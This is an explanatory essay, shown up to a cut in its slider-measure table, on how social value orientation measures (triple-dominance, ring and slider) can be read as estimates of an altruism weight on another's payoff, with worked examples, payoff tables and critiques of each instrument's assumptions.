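# Social value orientation measures as estimates of the weight an agent puts on others' payoffs

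## What a weight on another's payoff means

Social value orientation (SVO) is how a chooser trades off their own payoff against someone else's when dividing resources between them. Psychologists measure it by asking people to choose between pairs of payoffs, one for themselves and one for a stranger. Economists study much the same thing as "social preferences". The main instruments, the triple-dominance, ring and slider measures, convert these choices into a type, such as "prosocial" or "competitive", or into an angle, and readers often take the angle to show how much the chooser cares about the other person. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011), which introduced the slider, treats SVO as a continuous quantity, the amount someone will sacrifice to make another person better off, or perhaps worse off.

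Suppose a person can have 100 while a stranger gets 50, or can have 85 while the stranger also gets 85. The equal split costs the chooser 15 and brings the stranger 35. (In the first study that Murphy and colleagues ran, a unit was worth 50 Swiss cents, so the sacrifice would have been 7.50 francs and the stranger's gain 17.50.) Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how much a unit in the stranger's pocket counts beside a unit in the chooser's own. Call that number w, the altruism weight, and write

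U = own payoff + w × other's payoff.

An agent with a weight of zero is selfish, and one with a negative weight is spiteful. A linear chooser is an imagined agent that always picks the option with the highest U. It values the first option at 100 + 50w and the equal split at 85 + 85w, so it chooses the equal split when w exceeds 15/35, or about 0.43. With a weight of 0.2, it values the options at 110 and 102 and keeps the larger share, while with a weight of 0.5 it values them at 125 and 127.5 and chooses the equal split.

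The choice only puts a bound on w. Someone who takes 85 each might have a weight of 0.5 or 5. Extra options narrow the range. For example, *Reciprocity as an individual difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) reports an experiment in which 148 people made a single choice, for real money, among four divisions, each the best available for one particular motive. The ranges of w in the table come from comparing the four values of U.

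| Self / other | Motive the option serves best | Weights at which a linear chooser takes it | Share of people who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 15 | Competitive (largest lead over the other) | below −0.43 | 4.1% |
| 100 / 50 | Individualistic (largest own payoff) | −0.43 to 0.43 | 16.9% |
| 85 / 85 | Prosocial (largest sum) | 0.43 to 2.33 | 73.6% |
| 50 / 100 | Altruistic (largest payoff to the other) | above 2.33 | 5.4% |

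Nearly three quarters of the group took the equal split. If they were linear choosers, their weights lay between 0.43 and 2.33, so the label "prosocial" could apply equally to someone who values a stranger's unit half as much as their own and someone who values it twice as much.

### The payoff plane

The same arithmetic can be shown on a graph, which is where the angles come from. The graph, called the self–other payoff plane, has own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff on the vertical axis. Every division of resources is a point on it. The point for 85/85 is on the diagonal where the two payoffs are equal, above and a little to the left of the point for 100/50.

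For a linear chooser, points of equal utility on this plane form parallel straight lines with a slope of −1/w, because losing w units of one's own payoff while the other gains one unit leaves U unchanged. When w is exactly 15/35, the line through 100/50 also passes through 85/85, so the agent is indifferent between them.

Utility increases fastest at right angles to the indifference lines. A step of length one at an angle θ above the horizontal axis increases own payoff by cos θ, the other's payoff by sin θ, and utility by cos θ + w sin θ. The utility gain is largest when its derivative, −sin θ + w cos θ, equals zero, which gives tan θ = w. This θ is the preference angle, and w is the altruism weight. The threshold weight of 0.43 corresponds to a preference angle of 23.2°.

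Only the direction affects the choice. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change their ranking, so a linear chooser will behave the same way whether a researcher centres the graph at zero or at 50/50.

The familiar motives are particular directions in the plane:

- Individualistic, 0°. Only own payoff counts, and w is 0.
- Joint gain, 45°. A unit counts the same whoever gets it, and w is 1.
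- Altruistic, 90°. Only the other's payoff counts.
- Competitive, −45°. The chooser wants the largest lead, own payoff minus the other's, and w is −1.

UBC Sauder's guide *Ring Measure of Social Values* calls the orientation towards joint outcomes "cooperative", while Murphy and colleagues call it "prosocial". The directions between the named ones are just as meaningful. A chooser at 20° has a weight of 0.36 and will give up some of its own payoff when the loss is small enough relative to the other's gain, though it would still turn down the equal split in the opening example.

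The altruistic direction has no number beside it in the list because no finite w produces it. The formula for U fixes the weight on own payoff at one, and a pure altruist gives own payoff no weight at all. Raising w brings the angle closer without getting there: a weight of 10 gives 84.3° and a weight of 100 gives 89.4°. The remedy is to write both weights out,

U = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff,

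which at 90° leaves the other's payoff alone. Designers of artificial agents use this form too: *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) multiplies a self-driving car's payoff by cos θ and that of the vehicle behind it by sin θ, while *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) adds a term of the same shape to a learning agent's reward, with the average outcome of all the other agents in place of the single other's payoff.

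When own payoff has positive weight, the two formulas rank options identically, since dividing the second by cos θ gives the first. Otherwise, the rankings can differ. For example, the angles −45° and 135° both give w = −1 because they have the same tangent, but a chooser at −45° wants to be ahead and a chooser at 135° wants to be behind, a difference that only the angle records.

Averaging angles also gives a different result from averaging weights, because the same change in angle changes w more at larger angles. Going from 0° to 10° adds 0.18 to w, while going from 70° to 80° adds 2.92. If two linear choosers have preference angles of 0° and 80°, their mean angle is 40°, which corresponds to a weight of 0.84, but the mean of their weights is 2.84. A group's "average weight" therefore depends on whether the researcher averaged angles or weights.

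The word "angle" can also describe the rewards agents receive rather than their preferences. In *SocialJax* (2025), a software suite for training groups of artificial agents, it is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. Each agent has a target angle and loses utility as the actual one departs from it. Given a choice between 85/85 and 60/120, an agent with a 45° target takes the first because it aims for equal rewards, whereas a linear chooser with a 45° preference angle takes the second because it aims for the largest total (180 against 170). The slider score is an angle in the same plane, but it need not equal the preference angle either, because researchers compute it from the payoffs a person handed out.

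### Where the idea came from

The concept grew out of laboratory games, in which people often did not play as if only their own points mattered. *Social Propensities* (2017) uses a prisoner's dilemma to show why a weight on the other's payoff would change play. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives 8 points each and mutual defection 4 each, while a lone defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets nothing. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the player instead values the sum of the two payoffs, which means a weight of one on the other's payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 16, one-sided defection 12 and mutual defection 8, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. With a weight of w, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 8 + 8w and defecting 12, while cooperating against a defector is worth 12w and defecting 4 +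 4w. In both cases, cooperating is better when w is above 0.5.

In most such games, a player's move also reflects a guess about what the other player will do. David Messick and Charles McClintock removed the guess in *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games* (1968) by studying social motives through decomposed games. In a decomposed game, a player chooses between fixed pairs of payoffs to self and other, such as 100/50 and 85/85, and the other's action does not affect the options. Messick and McClintock said that an option "dominates" for a motive if it serves that motive best, and the triple-dominance measure takes its name from this term.

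In *Toward a model of interpersonal motivation in experimental games*, Griesinger and Livingston (1973) replaced the earlier list of motives with a single parameter, motivational orientation, which is the relative weights a person gives to their own and the other's outcomes. They showed that the earlier motives were particular values of this parameter. They also interpreted the dominance classes geometrically and reported an experiment as evidence that the measure is valid and reliable.

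The arrow from 100/50 to 85/85 runs 15 to the left and 35 up, a direction of 113.2°. A linear chooser picks 85/85 if its preference angle is within 90° of that direction, which for the four ideal directions means above 23.2°. The individualistic and competitive directions are both below 23.2°, and the joint-gain and altruistic directions are both above it, so this choice can't distinguish the motives within either pair. Every choice between two options divides the circle of directions in half, and an instrument locates someone's preference angle by using several choices that divide it at different places.

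### What the reading assumes

MacCrimmon and Messick (1976) assumed in *A framework for social motives* that a person's preferences over outcomes reveal their social motives. Inferring a single number from those preferences requires stronger assumptions, which later sections test against the evidence.

In a linear model, the weight has to be constant. A chooser that gives up 15 to bring someone 35 will also give up 15,000 to bring them 35,000, however much either already has. If a person can keep any amount x between 50 and 100, with 150 − x going to the other, their utility is (1 − w)x + 150w, where w is the weight. They will keep 100 if w is below one and 50 if it is above one. A person who chooses 75 each fits the model only if w is exactly one, and they would then be equally satisfied with any other division. A linear model therefore explains little about this kind of compromise, which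 is not unusual.

A score describes the chooser in general only if the weight is also the same for every recipient. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which infers agents' altruism from their behaviour, lists this among its simplifying assumptions. The assumption looks doubtful for people. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Sawyer in which people's orientations differed sharply depending on whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist.

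The weight w also depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. If a point were worth 50 cents to the chooser and one franc to the other person, a weight of 0.43 per point would be a weight of only 0.21 per franc. Even when a point is worth the same amount of money to both, that money may matter much more to one person than to the other, and a chooser dividing it with an anonymous stranger does not know how much it matters to them. The instruments can therefore estimate a weight on payoffs, but estimating a weight on the other person's welfare would require further information about that person.

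The linear model also leaves out any concern for equality as such. Ackermann and colleagues give a utility function that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two payoffs. With such a penalty, a person who puts no weight on the other's payoff can still choose 85 each over 100 for themselves and 50 for the other, as long as the penalty is more than 0.3 per unit of the gap. An observer who assumed the linear model would infer that this person's w is at least 0.43.

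Lastly, the model leaves out what the other person did beforehand. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) found that people made sacrifices to raise everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst-off, but became unwilling when others would not do the same, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues define reciprocity as this kind of shift, the difference between a person's SVO towards someone they know nothing about and their SVO once they have learned something about the other person. Detecting it takes two measurements, and a single score from choices about an anonymous stranger is only the first.

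## Decomposed games and the triple-dominance measure

Someone who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may care nothing for the other player, or may care a good deal but expect the other to defect. *The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Hartman, 1972) listed at least five motives for defecting. A player might want the largest payoff, the largest lead over the other player, or the smallest payoff for the other, which all reflect how the player values the two payoffs. A player might also want to avoid risk or to control what the other does next, which depend on what the player expects of the other.

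Even a linear chooser's weight can be hard to infer from its moves. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. For an agent with a weight of 0.5, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 4.5 and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 1.5. The agent will therefore defect if it thinks the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, and cooperate otherwise, so an observer who doesn't know what the agent believes can't work out its weight.

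A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because people's expectations of others vary with their orientation. *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations* (Van Lange, Otten and colleagues, 1997) cites earlier research in which prosocials expected more cooperation from others than individualists and competitors did. If prosocials then cooperate more, the reason could be the higher weight they put on others' payoffs or their greater optimism about others' cooperation. Hartman tried to separate the motives with a larger matrix of six options, but each player's payoff still depended on the other's move. In a decomposed game, the chooser knows exactly what each option will give to both people.

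### One dilemma, many decompositions

Suppose two players each choose between C, which gives the chooser nothing and the other player 3, and D, which gives the chooser 1 and the other player nothing. Each player's total is what they gave themselves plus what the other gave them. Two players who choose C get 3 each. If only one of them chooses D, that player gets 1 + 3 = 4 and the other gets nothing. Adding up all the combinations gives a prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's total first:

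| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player chooses D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now let C give the chooser 1 and the other 2, and let D give the chooser 2 and take 1 from the other. The totals are the same. A linear chooser also behaves the same way in both versions, because choosing C over D always gives the chooser 1 less and the other 3 more. In the first version, C is worth 3w and D is worth 1, so the chooser takes C when w is above 1/3. In the second, C is worth 1 + 2w and D is worth 2 − w, so the threshold is again 1/3.

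Only some matrices have a decomposition. If C gives (a, b) and D gives (c, d), with the chooser's payoff first, the totals are:

- a + b for mutual cooperation
- c + d for mutual defection
- c + b for a lone defector
- a + d for a lone cooperator

The two mutual outcomes add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two one-sided outcomes. A symmetric matrix can therefore be decomposed only if these sums are equal. The matrix above can be decomposed, since 3 + 1 = 4 + 0, but the dilemma with a payoff of 5 for the lone defector cannot, since 3 + 1 is less than 5 + 0. When the sums are equal, there are infinitely many decompositions, because an experimenter can pick any value for a and work out the other three numbers from it.

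Matching sums also make a linear chooser's beliefs about what the other will do irrelevant, because the chooser's loss and the other's gain from cooperation then don't depend on the other's choice. Beliefs can still matter to people who aren't linear choosers, such as those who cooperate only when they expect cooperation in return.

### Does the decomposition matter?

If people had constant weights, it shouldn't matter which decomposition of a dilemma they saw. The psychologist Dean Pruitt tested this in an experiment published in 1967. He thought that the usual matrix was unrealistic in tying every payoff to a joint action, when people often see value in what each person does individually. His pairs, either two men or two women, played one dilemma as a matrix or in one of three decomposed forms. Hartman lists the payoffs. Mutual cooperation gave 12 each and mutual defection 6 each, while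 a lone defector got 18 and the cooperator nothing. The decomposed choices, written as self/other, were:

- 6/6 or 12/−6
- 0/12 or 6/0
- −6/18 or 0/6

In each pair, the cooperative option comes first and gives the chooser 6 less and the other player 12 more than the second option. A linear chooser would take it when w is above 0.5.

Hartman reports that the choice between 6/6 and 12/−6 produced the least cooperation, and that Pruitt found no difference between men and women. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, describe how cooperation changed over time but give no percentages. Cooperation fell below its level in the matrix game for one decomposition and rose above it for the other two. For one of those two, it rose steeply and stayed high, and for the other it reached the same level more slowly.

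Keiffer and Deutsch then ran their own experiment with a different matrix. Its payoffs are those of the 3, 0, 4, 1 matrix above, multiplied by ten and then reduced by 20, so the threshold weight is again 1/3. Participants played for pennies and believed they were playing other people, but in most rounds a fixed programme made the other player's moves. The table gives the average number of cooperative choices in the first 30 rounds, with six people in each cell.

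| Presentation (cooperate or defect, self/other) | Other always cooperates | Other copies the last move | Other never cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 17.2 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| 0/10 or 10/−20 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| −10/20 or 0/−10 | 8.5 | 17.2 | 10.0 |
| 10/0 or 20/−30 | 26.2 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

When the partner always cooperated, people choosing between 10/0 and 20/−30 cooperated more than four times as often as people choosing between 0/10 and 10/−20. The effect of the presentation depended significantly on the partner's strategy and almost disappeared when the partner never cooperated.

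These results are evidence against a constant weight on others' payoffs. Planning for later rounds can't explain them, because the total payoffs were identical in every presentation, and a player who cared only about totals would have planned the same way each time. People must have responded to something in the payoff pairs themselves.

It is less clear what participants were responding to. Pruitt suggested that players either react differently to each other's moves or develop different goals as the game goes on. Keiffer and Deutsch suggested that people avoided taking 20 while making someone else lose 30 because it looks greedy, though they acknowledged having no data for this. Their explanation fits Pruitt's result badly. The greediest-looking choice in his experiment was taking 12 while making the other player lose 6, yet players cooperated least when they had that option. Presentation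 also made little difference in Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment when participants actually played each other, as Pruitt's participants did. Keiffer and Deutsch's averages are rough because each cell had only six people, and individual totals ranged from 1 to 30 within a single cell. The two experiments give good reason to think that presentation can change behaviour, but the direction of the effect differed between them.

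A decomposition could also affect behaviour by hiding the matrix. Pincus and Bixenstine (1977), in *Cooperation in the Decomposed Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, asked whether the effect comes from the information a decomposition reveals or the information it conceals. They compared people who saw a decomposition alone with people who saw it beside the matrix. Concealment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Keiffer and Deutsch had participants work out the result of every combination of choices before playing, and the presentations still produced different behaviour.

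### The nine items

The triple-dominance measure uses decomposed games without the repeated play, in nine items with three options each. In an example from Van Lange and colleagues, a person chooses between 480 points for themselves and 80 for the other, 540 and 280, or 480 and 480. The first option counts as competitive because it gives the largest lead over the other person (400 points, against 260 and 0). The second counts as individualistic because it gives the largest own payoff. The third counts as prosocial because it has both the largest total (960, against 820 and 560) and the smallest gap between the two payoffs. Researchers assign a type to anyone who makes at least six choices of that type.

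A linear chooser values the options as follows:

- Prosocial: 480 + 480w
- Individualistic: 540 + 280w
- Competitive: 480 + 80w

The prosocial option beats the individualistic one when 200w is more than 60, which means w is above 0.3. The competitive option beats the individualistic one when w is below −0.3. Between these cut-offs, the agent takes the individualistic option, 540/280. The same calculation works for all nine items. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) lists their payoffs.

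| Item | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive | Prosocial if w is above | Competitive if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480/480 | 540/280 | 480/80 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 500/500 | 560/300 | 500/100 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 520/520 | 580/320 | 520/120 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 490/490 | 560/300 | 500/100 | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 500/500 | 560/300 | 490/90 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 500/500 | 570/300 | 500/100 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
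| 7 | 510/510 | 560/300 | 510/110 | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 500/500 | 550/300 | 500/100 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 490/490 | 540/300 | 480/100 | 0.26 | −0.30 |

The cut-offs vary a little between items, but under the six-of-nine rule the boundaries between categories are at weights of 0.3 and −0.3, or preference angles of 16.7° and −16.7°. A linear chooser with a weight w just above 0.3 makes seven prosocial choices, and one with w just below 0.3 makes three prosocial choices and six individualistic ones. As w falls past −0.3, the number of competitive choices rises from two to seven.

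The measure therefore gives only a range for w. "Prosocial" means a weight above 0.3, with no upper limit, because no item has an option that gives the other person more than the equal split. Someone with a weight of 0.4, someone with a weight of 4 and a pure altruist all make nine prosocial choices. "Competitive" likewise means any weight below −0.3. Using nine items doesn't narrow these ranges, because the items all have nearly the same cut-offs. The repetition helps to average out careless answers, but a finer estimate would need items with other cut-offs, say 0.1, 0.6 and 1.5.

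Van Lange and colleagues cite an interpretation of the types as weights, in which only competitors give negative weight to the other's outcomes. But the cut-offs for individualists are −0.3 and 0.3, so some individualists also give negative weight. An individualist could have a weight of 0.2 and give up 10 points to bring a stranger 60, or have a weight of −0.2 and give up 10 points to take 60 away from them.

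Liu and colleagues note that the three options correspond to angles of 45°, 0° and −45°. These are the directions of the ideal motives, but a person whose preference angle is far from 45° can still choose the prosocial option on every item. The label also depends on the payoffs the designers chose. In the choice between 100/50 and 85/85 discussed earlier, a linear chooser needs a weight above 0.43 to take the equal split, so an agent with a weight of 0.4 would look selfish there and prosocial on the triple-dominance measure. Because the prosocial option is always an equal split, inequality aversion can also lead someone to choose it.

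### What the instructions add

Van Lange and colleagues told participants that the other person was someone they didn't know and would never knowingly meet. The points were imaginary, and participants had to suppose that both people valued them. Participants therefore gave up nothing real by answering prosocially, so they may have been trying to look generous. In one study, the researchers gave participants 12 true-or-false questions designed to detect this tendency, and scores did not differ significantly between the orientation types. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because the questions had low internal consistency (an alpha of 0.49) and the comparison involved about 120 people.

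The instructions also said that the other person would be making choices, to create some interdependence. If those choices affect both people's points too, the items turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both people choose between 480/480 and 540/280. Two prosocial choices give each person 960 and two individualistic choices give each 820, while a person who makes the only individualistic choice gets 1,020 and leaves the other with 760. Whatever the other person does, choosing individualistically gains the chooser 60 points and loses the other 200. The threshold weight is therefore still 0.3, and a linear chooser would ignore the other's choices. A person who is generous only towards people they expect to be generous might not. People can't react to each other's choices, because they never see them, but the measure doesn't entirely remove the influence of their expectations.

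### People who fit no type

Three studies by Van Lange and colleagues report how many people the six-of-nine rule left without a type: 115 of 573, 16 of 136, and 87 of 631, or about 16% of all participants. The researchers excluded these people from comparisons between the types, which also makes each type seem more common. In the study of 631 people, prosocials made up 57% of those with a type but only 49% of all participants.

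A linear chooser would almost never be left without a type. As the weight w rises past 0.3, the number of prosocial choices jumps from three to seven, so four or five is possible only if w is exactly 0.3, where the agent is indifferent on four of the items. People without a type must either be making errors or have preferences that a single weight doesn't describe.

The rule is good at excluding people who aren't paying attention. Someone who picks at random has only a 13% chance of making six matching choices. Always ticking the first option doesn't produce a type either, because the order of the options varies from item to item. Liu and colleagues count this as a strength, but they point out that the rule can also exclude people with genuine preferences, such as someone who makes five prosocial choices and four individualistic ones to be partly generous. No item offers a compromise between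 480/480 and 540/280, so people can express one only by varying their answers across items.

Errors affect some people much more than others. Someone with a high weight who makes a random error on one item in ten will fail the rule less than 1% of the time. Someone whose weight is so close to 0.3 that each choice between the prosocial and individualistic options is a coin toss will fail it about half the time. If errors are the main cause, excluding people without a type mostly removes those near the boundaries and makes the remaining types look more distinct than they are. A small retest by Murphy and colleagues fits this explanation. Of ten people who had failed the rule, nine received a type when they took the measure again a week later (five individualists, three prosocials and one competitor).

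## The ring measure

The ring measure uses choices whose cut-offs are spread around the whole circle of preference angles, whereas the triple-dominance items all have nearly the same cut-offs. The measure is based on Griesinger and Livingston's geometry. In *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour* (1984), Liebrand sorted people into altruistic, cooperative, individualistic and competitive types before they played a conservation game in groups of 7 or 20. Competitive people took the most from the shared resource, and cooperative and altruistic people took the least. In 1988, Liebrand and McClintock published a computerised procedure called *The ring measure of social values*.

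### Twenty-four choices around a circle

The version that UBC Sauder describes uses 24 pairs of payoffs, each with one payoff for self and one for the other person. The pairs are points spaced 15° apart on a circle centred on zero in the self–other payoff plane. Each of the 24 choices is between two neighbouring points.

UBC Sauder's sample item offers a choice between $14.50 for the chooser with −$3.90 for the other person, and $13.00 with −$7.00. The first option is the point at −15° on a circle with a radius of $15. The point at −30° would be $13.00 and −$7.50, so −$7.00 is probably a misprint. With the corrected figure, the second option costs the chooser $1.50 and the other person $3.60. A linear chooser takes it only if w, the weight on the other person's payoff, is below about −0.4.

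In 18 of the 24 choices, at least one option takes money from someone. The other six, between 0° and 90°, have no negative payoffs.

Every trade-off also appears twice, on opposite sides of the circle. On the $15 circle, the point at 0° gives the chooser $15.00 and the other person nothing, while the point at 15° gives the chooser $14.49 and the other person $3.88. Choosing the second point costs the chooser 51 cents and brings the other person $3.88. On the opposite side, the chooser can lose $15.00 while the other person loses nothing, or lose $14.49 while the other person loses $3.88. Taking the larger loss again costs the chooser 51 cents and saves the other person $3.88. A linear chooser makes both sacrifices if w is above 0.13 and neither if it is below.

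### From choices to an angle

Researchers separately total the payoffs a person chose for themselves and for the other person. The two totals define a vector from the centre of the circle. Its angle is the person's orientation, and its length shows how consistently they chose.

A linear chooser with a weight of 0.5 has a preference angle of 26.6°. Given two points on the circle, it prefers the one whose direction is closer to 26.6°. The point at 30°, which gives $12.99 to the chooser and $7.50 to the other, is the closest, so the chooser picks it twice, once over each neighbour. It never picks the opposite point, at 210°, because both neighbours are better. It picks each of the other 22 points once, over the neighbour that is further from 26.6°.

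Those 22 points form 11 opposite pairs, and the payoffs in each pair cancel out. The total is therefore twice the point at 30°, or $25.98 for the chooser and $15.00 for the other. The vector has an angle of 30° and a length of $30, which is twice the radius and the maximum length that any set of answers can produce.

Agents with preference angles between 22.5° and 37.5° would all make the same choices. The ring measure therefore gives a linear chooser's preference angle rounded to the nearest multiple of 15°.

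| Ring angle | Preference angle | Altruism weight (w) |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | −52.5° to −37.5° | −1.30 to −0.77 |
| −15° | −22.5° to −7.5° | −0.41 to −0.13 |
| 0° | −7.5° to 7.5° | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| 15° | 7.5° to 22.5° | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| 30° | 22.5° to 37.5° | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| 45° | 37.5° to 52.5° | 0.77 to 1.30 |
| 60° | 52.5° to 67.5° | 1.30 to 2.41 |
| 75° | 67.5° to 82.5° | 2.41 to 7.60 |
| 90° | 82.5° to 97.5° | above 7.60, or a zero or negative weight on own payoff |

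The ring measure is much finer than the triple-dominance measure, which can't distinguish a weight of 0.4 from a weight of 4. On the ring, these weights give angles of 15° and 75°. The ring measure is most precise for small weights. It also gives angles beyond 90° for people who put a negative weight on their own payoff. *Social Propensities* lists covering the full circle as one requirement of an ideal measure.

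The boundaries between types are at fixed angles. Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986), in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, needed only two groups, so they combined altruists with cooperators (22.5° to 112.5°) and individualists with competitors (−67.5° to 22.5°). Halving each range gives the four separate types, adding boundaries at 67.5° and −22.5°. An individualist has a weight between −0.41 and 0.41, and a cooperator between 0.41 and 2.41. Since the triple-dominance boundary is at 0.3, a linear chooser with a weight of 0.35 is prosocial on that measure and individualistic on the ring.

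Liebrand and colleagues used an earlier version with 32 choices on two circles, with radii of $7.00 and $8.50. Each circle had 16 points, 22.5° apart. One choice offered either $3.30 for the chooser and $7.90 for the other, or $6.00 for each. If both circles used the same directions, a linear chooser with any weight from 0.20 to 0.67 would have a ring angle of 22.5°, which is on the boundary between the two groups, so the chooser's type would depend on how the payoffs were rounded. The 24-point version avoids this problem because its boundaries fall midway between possible angles.

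### What a short vector can mean

Liebrand and colleagues classified a person only if more than 60% of their choices matched a consistent pattern for one of the orientations. They did not use the length of the vector to judge consistency. Of 133 people, 126 met the 60% criterion, and on average 88% of their choices matched.

The 60% rule is lenient. Someone who tossed a coin for all 32 choices would have an 11% chance of matching any given pattern often enough. The rule can also count a reasonable preference as partly inconsistent. If the patterns were those of the ideal motives, a linear chooser with a preference angle of 22.5° who made no errors would match the individualistic pattern on only 28 of 32 choices, or 87.5%. The vector's length avoids this problem because it is the same for linear choosers at every angle on the grid.

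A short vector can still have more than one cause, the most obvious being carelessness. If someone errs on one item in ten, and the errors are spread evenly around the circle, the vector shrinks to about 80% of its maximum length. With errors on one item in five, it shrinks to 60%. Entirely random answers typically produce a vector about a third of the maximum length, because they rarely cancel out exactly.

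The effect of an error depends on which pair of options it involves. Suppose an individualist mistakenly chooses $14.49 for themselves and $3.88 for the other over $15.00 and nothing. The mistake costs them 51 cents and turns the vector by 7.5°, but the vector keeps 99% of its length. If they instead choose nothing for themselves and $15.00 for the other over $3.88 and $14.49, the mistake costs them $3.88. The vector loses 13% of its length and hardly turns. Length is therefore worst at detecting errors between options that the person values almost equally. These errors are probably the most common, and they change the angle most.

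A concern for equality can also shorten the vector. Someone who cares only about making the two payoffs equal likes the points at 45° and 225° equally well, since both people gain $10.61 at the first and lose $10.61 at the second. They choose each of these points twice and never choose the points at −45° and 135°. The chosen payoffs add up to zero, so the vector has zero length even though the person followed their rule without error.

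Milder inequality aversion is harder to spot. Suppose someone puts no weight on the other's payoff in itself, but values each outcome at their own payoff minus half the gap between the two payoffs. Their favourite point is at 45° and their least favourite is at 165°. Their ring angle is 15°, and their vector has 87% of the maximum length. A researcher using the linear model would wrongly infer that this person puts a weight between 0.13 and 0.41 on the other's payoff and gave a few careless answers.

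People may also treat losses differently from gains. Suppose someone gives the other person's payoffs a weight of 0.5 but counts their own losses double. Their ring angle is 22.5° when the circle is centred on zero, but it would be 30° if the researcher moved the circle so that every payoff was positive. On the centred circle, the vector keeps 99% of its length, so the problem is hard to detect from the length. Other preferences shift the angle the opposite way. Someone who ignores the other person's gains but counts the other's losses as heavily as their own also has an angle of 22.5° on the centred circle, but 0° on the moved one.

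Moving or resizing the circle makes no difference for a linear chooser. Chan, Chowhan and colleagues (1998) tested this with 113 people. The proportions of each type did not change significantly, but the angles became more cooperative when the circle contained only positive payoffs, as they would if people gave extra weight to their own losses. In *Value orientations, income and displacement effects, and voluntary contributions*, a later analysis by largely the same researchers, Buckley, Chan and colleagues found no significant effect of moving or resizing the circle. However, they also found that ring angles helped to explain how much people contributed in a voluntary contribution game only when the circle was centred on zero. It is therefore unclear whether losses change the average angle, but a ring without losses may not measure the same thing as a ring with them.

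The individual answers can help separate these explanations, but adding up the payoffs discards this information. A linear chooser picks one point twice and never picks the opposite point. Someone who cares only about equality has two favourites, at 45° and 225°. Someone who weighs losses differently may have one favourite and one least favourite that are not opposite each other, as a mildly inequality-averse person does. Careless answers tend to produce several favourites scattered around the circle.

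### The 55% result

Murphy and colleagues gave 56 people both the ring measure and the slider measure, in which people choose a point on a line of possible allocations. Only 55% gave internally consistent answers on the ring, while 98% passed the slider's transitivity check, which tests whether someone's choices fit a single ranking of the four ideal allocations. Murphy and colleagues concluded that almost everyone has well-defined social preferences and that the ring is not particularly well suited to measuring them.

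The comparison exaggerates the difference between the instruments, because the slider's test is much easier to pass. Random answers to its six comparisons would produce a consistent ranking 24 times in 64. Murphy and colleagues don't state their criterion for the ring, but if it required all 24 answers to match those of a linear chooser, an error rate of only 2.5% per item would make about 45% of people fail. With the same error rate on the slider's six comparisons, about 93% of people would still pass, partly because half of all single errors just swap two neighbours in the ranking, which leaves it consistent. Most of the gap between 55% and 98% could therefore come from the number of chances to make a mistake.

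The retests provide better evidence against the ring, because its angles were much less stable than the slider's (a correlation of 0.60, against 0.92). If people's preferences had been changing from week to week, that should have lowered both correlations.

Losses can't explain the ring's poor results here, because Murphy and colleagues rescaled all the payoffs to between 0 and 100. Part of the reason may be that the options are so close. On that scale, an individualist has to choose between 100 for themselves with 50 for the other, and about 98 for themselves with 63 for the other. Choosing the second option costs them about 85 Swiss centimes, and only if a lottery selects both them and that choice for payment. Many people wouldn't think hard about such a small difference, particularly when they have 23 similar choices to make.

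Some of the people who failed may have answered without error. A person who dislikes inequality can fail a test based on the linear model yet pass the slider's check, which requires only a consistent ranking. Such a person fails because the scoring wrongly assumes that a single direction can describe their preferences.

The ring measure assigned a type to everyone in the first session and to all but 2% in the second session that used it, so many of those types must belong to the people whose answers were not internally consistent.

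## The slider measure and the weights its score allows

The slider measure has a quarter as many items as the ring measure, but each answer can express a compromise. A person picks a point on a line of possible divisions, such as the line from 100/50 to 50/100, instead of choosing between only two or three.

The paper form prints nine options along each line. Murphy and colleagues ask people to mark one and write the two payoffs beside it, which shows whether they understood the task. People can also mark a point between two printed options, but they very rarely do, according to Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) in *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation Slider*, a manual for software that runs the measure. In the online version, the payoffs change as the person drags a slider.

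### Six lines between four points

Each line joins two of the four divisions that Ackermann and colleagues offered in a single choice: 85/15 (competitive), 100/50 (individualistic), 85/85 (prosocial) and 50/100 (altruistic). Apart from rounding, these points lie on a circle of radius 50 around 50/50 in the self–other payoff plane, at −45°, 0°, 45° and 90°. Each of the six possible pairs has one item.

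| Item | From | To | Cost to the chooser | Gain to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85/15 | 85/85 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 85/15 | 100/50 | −15 (a gain) | 35 |
| 3 | 85/85 | 50/100 | 35 | 15 |
| 4 | 85/15 | 50/100 | 35 | 85 |
| 5 | 100/50 | 50/100 | 50 | 50 |
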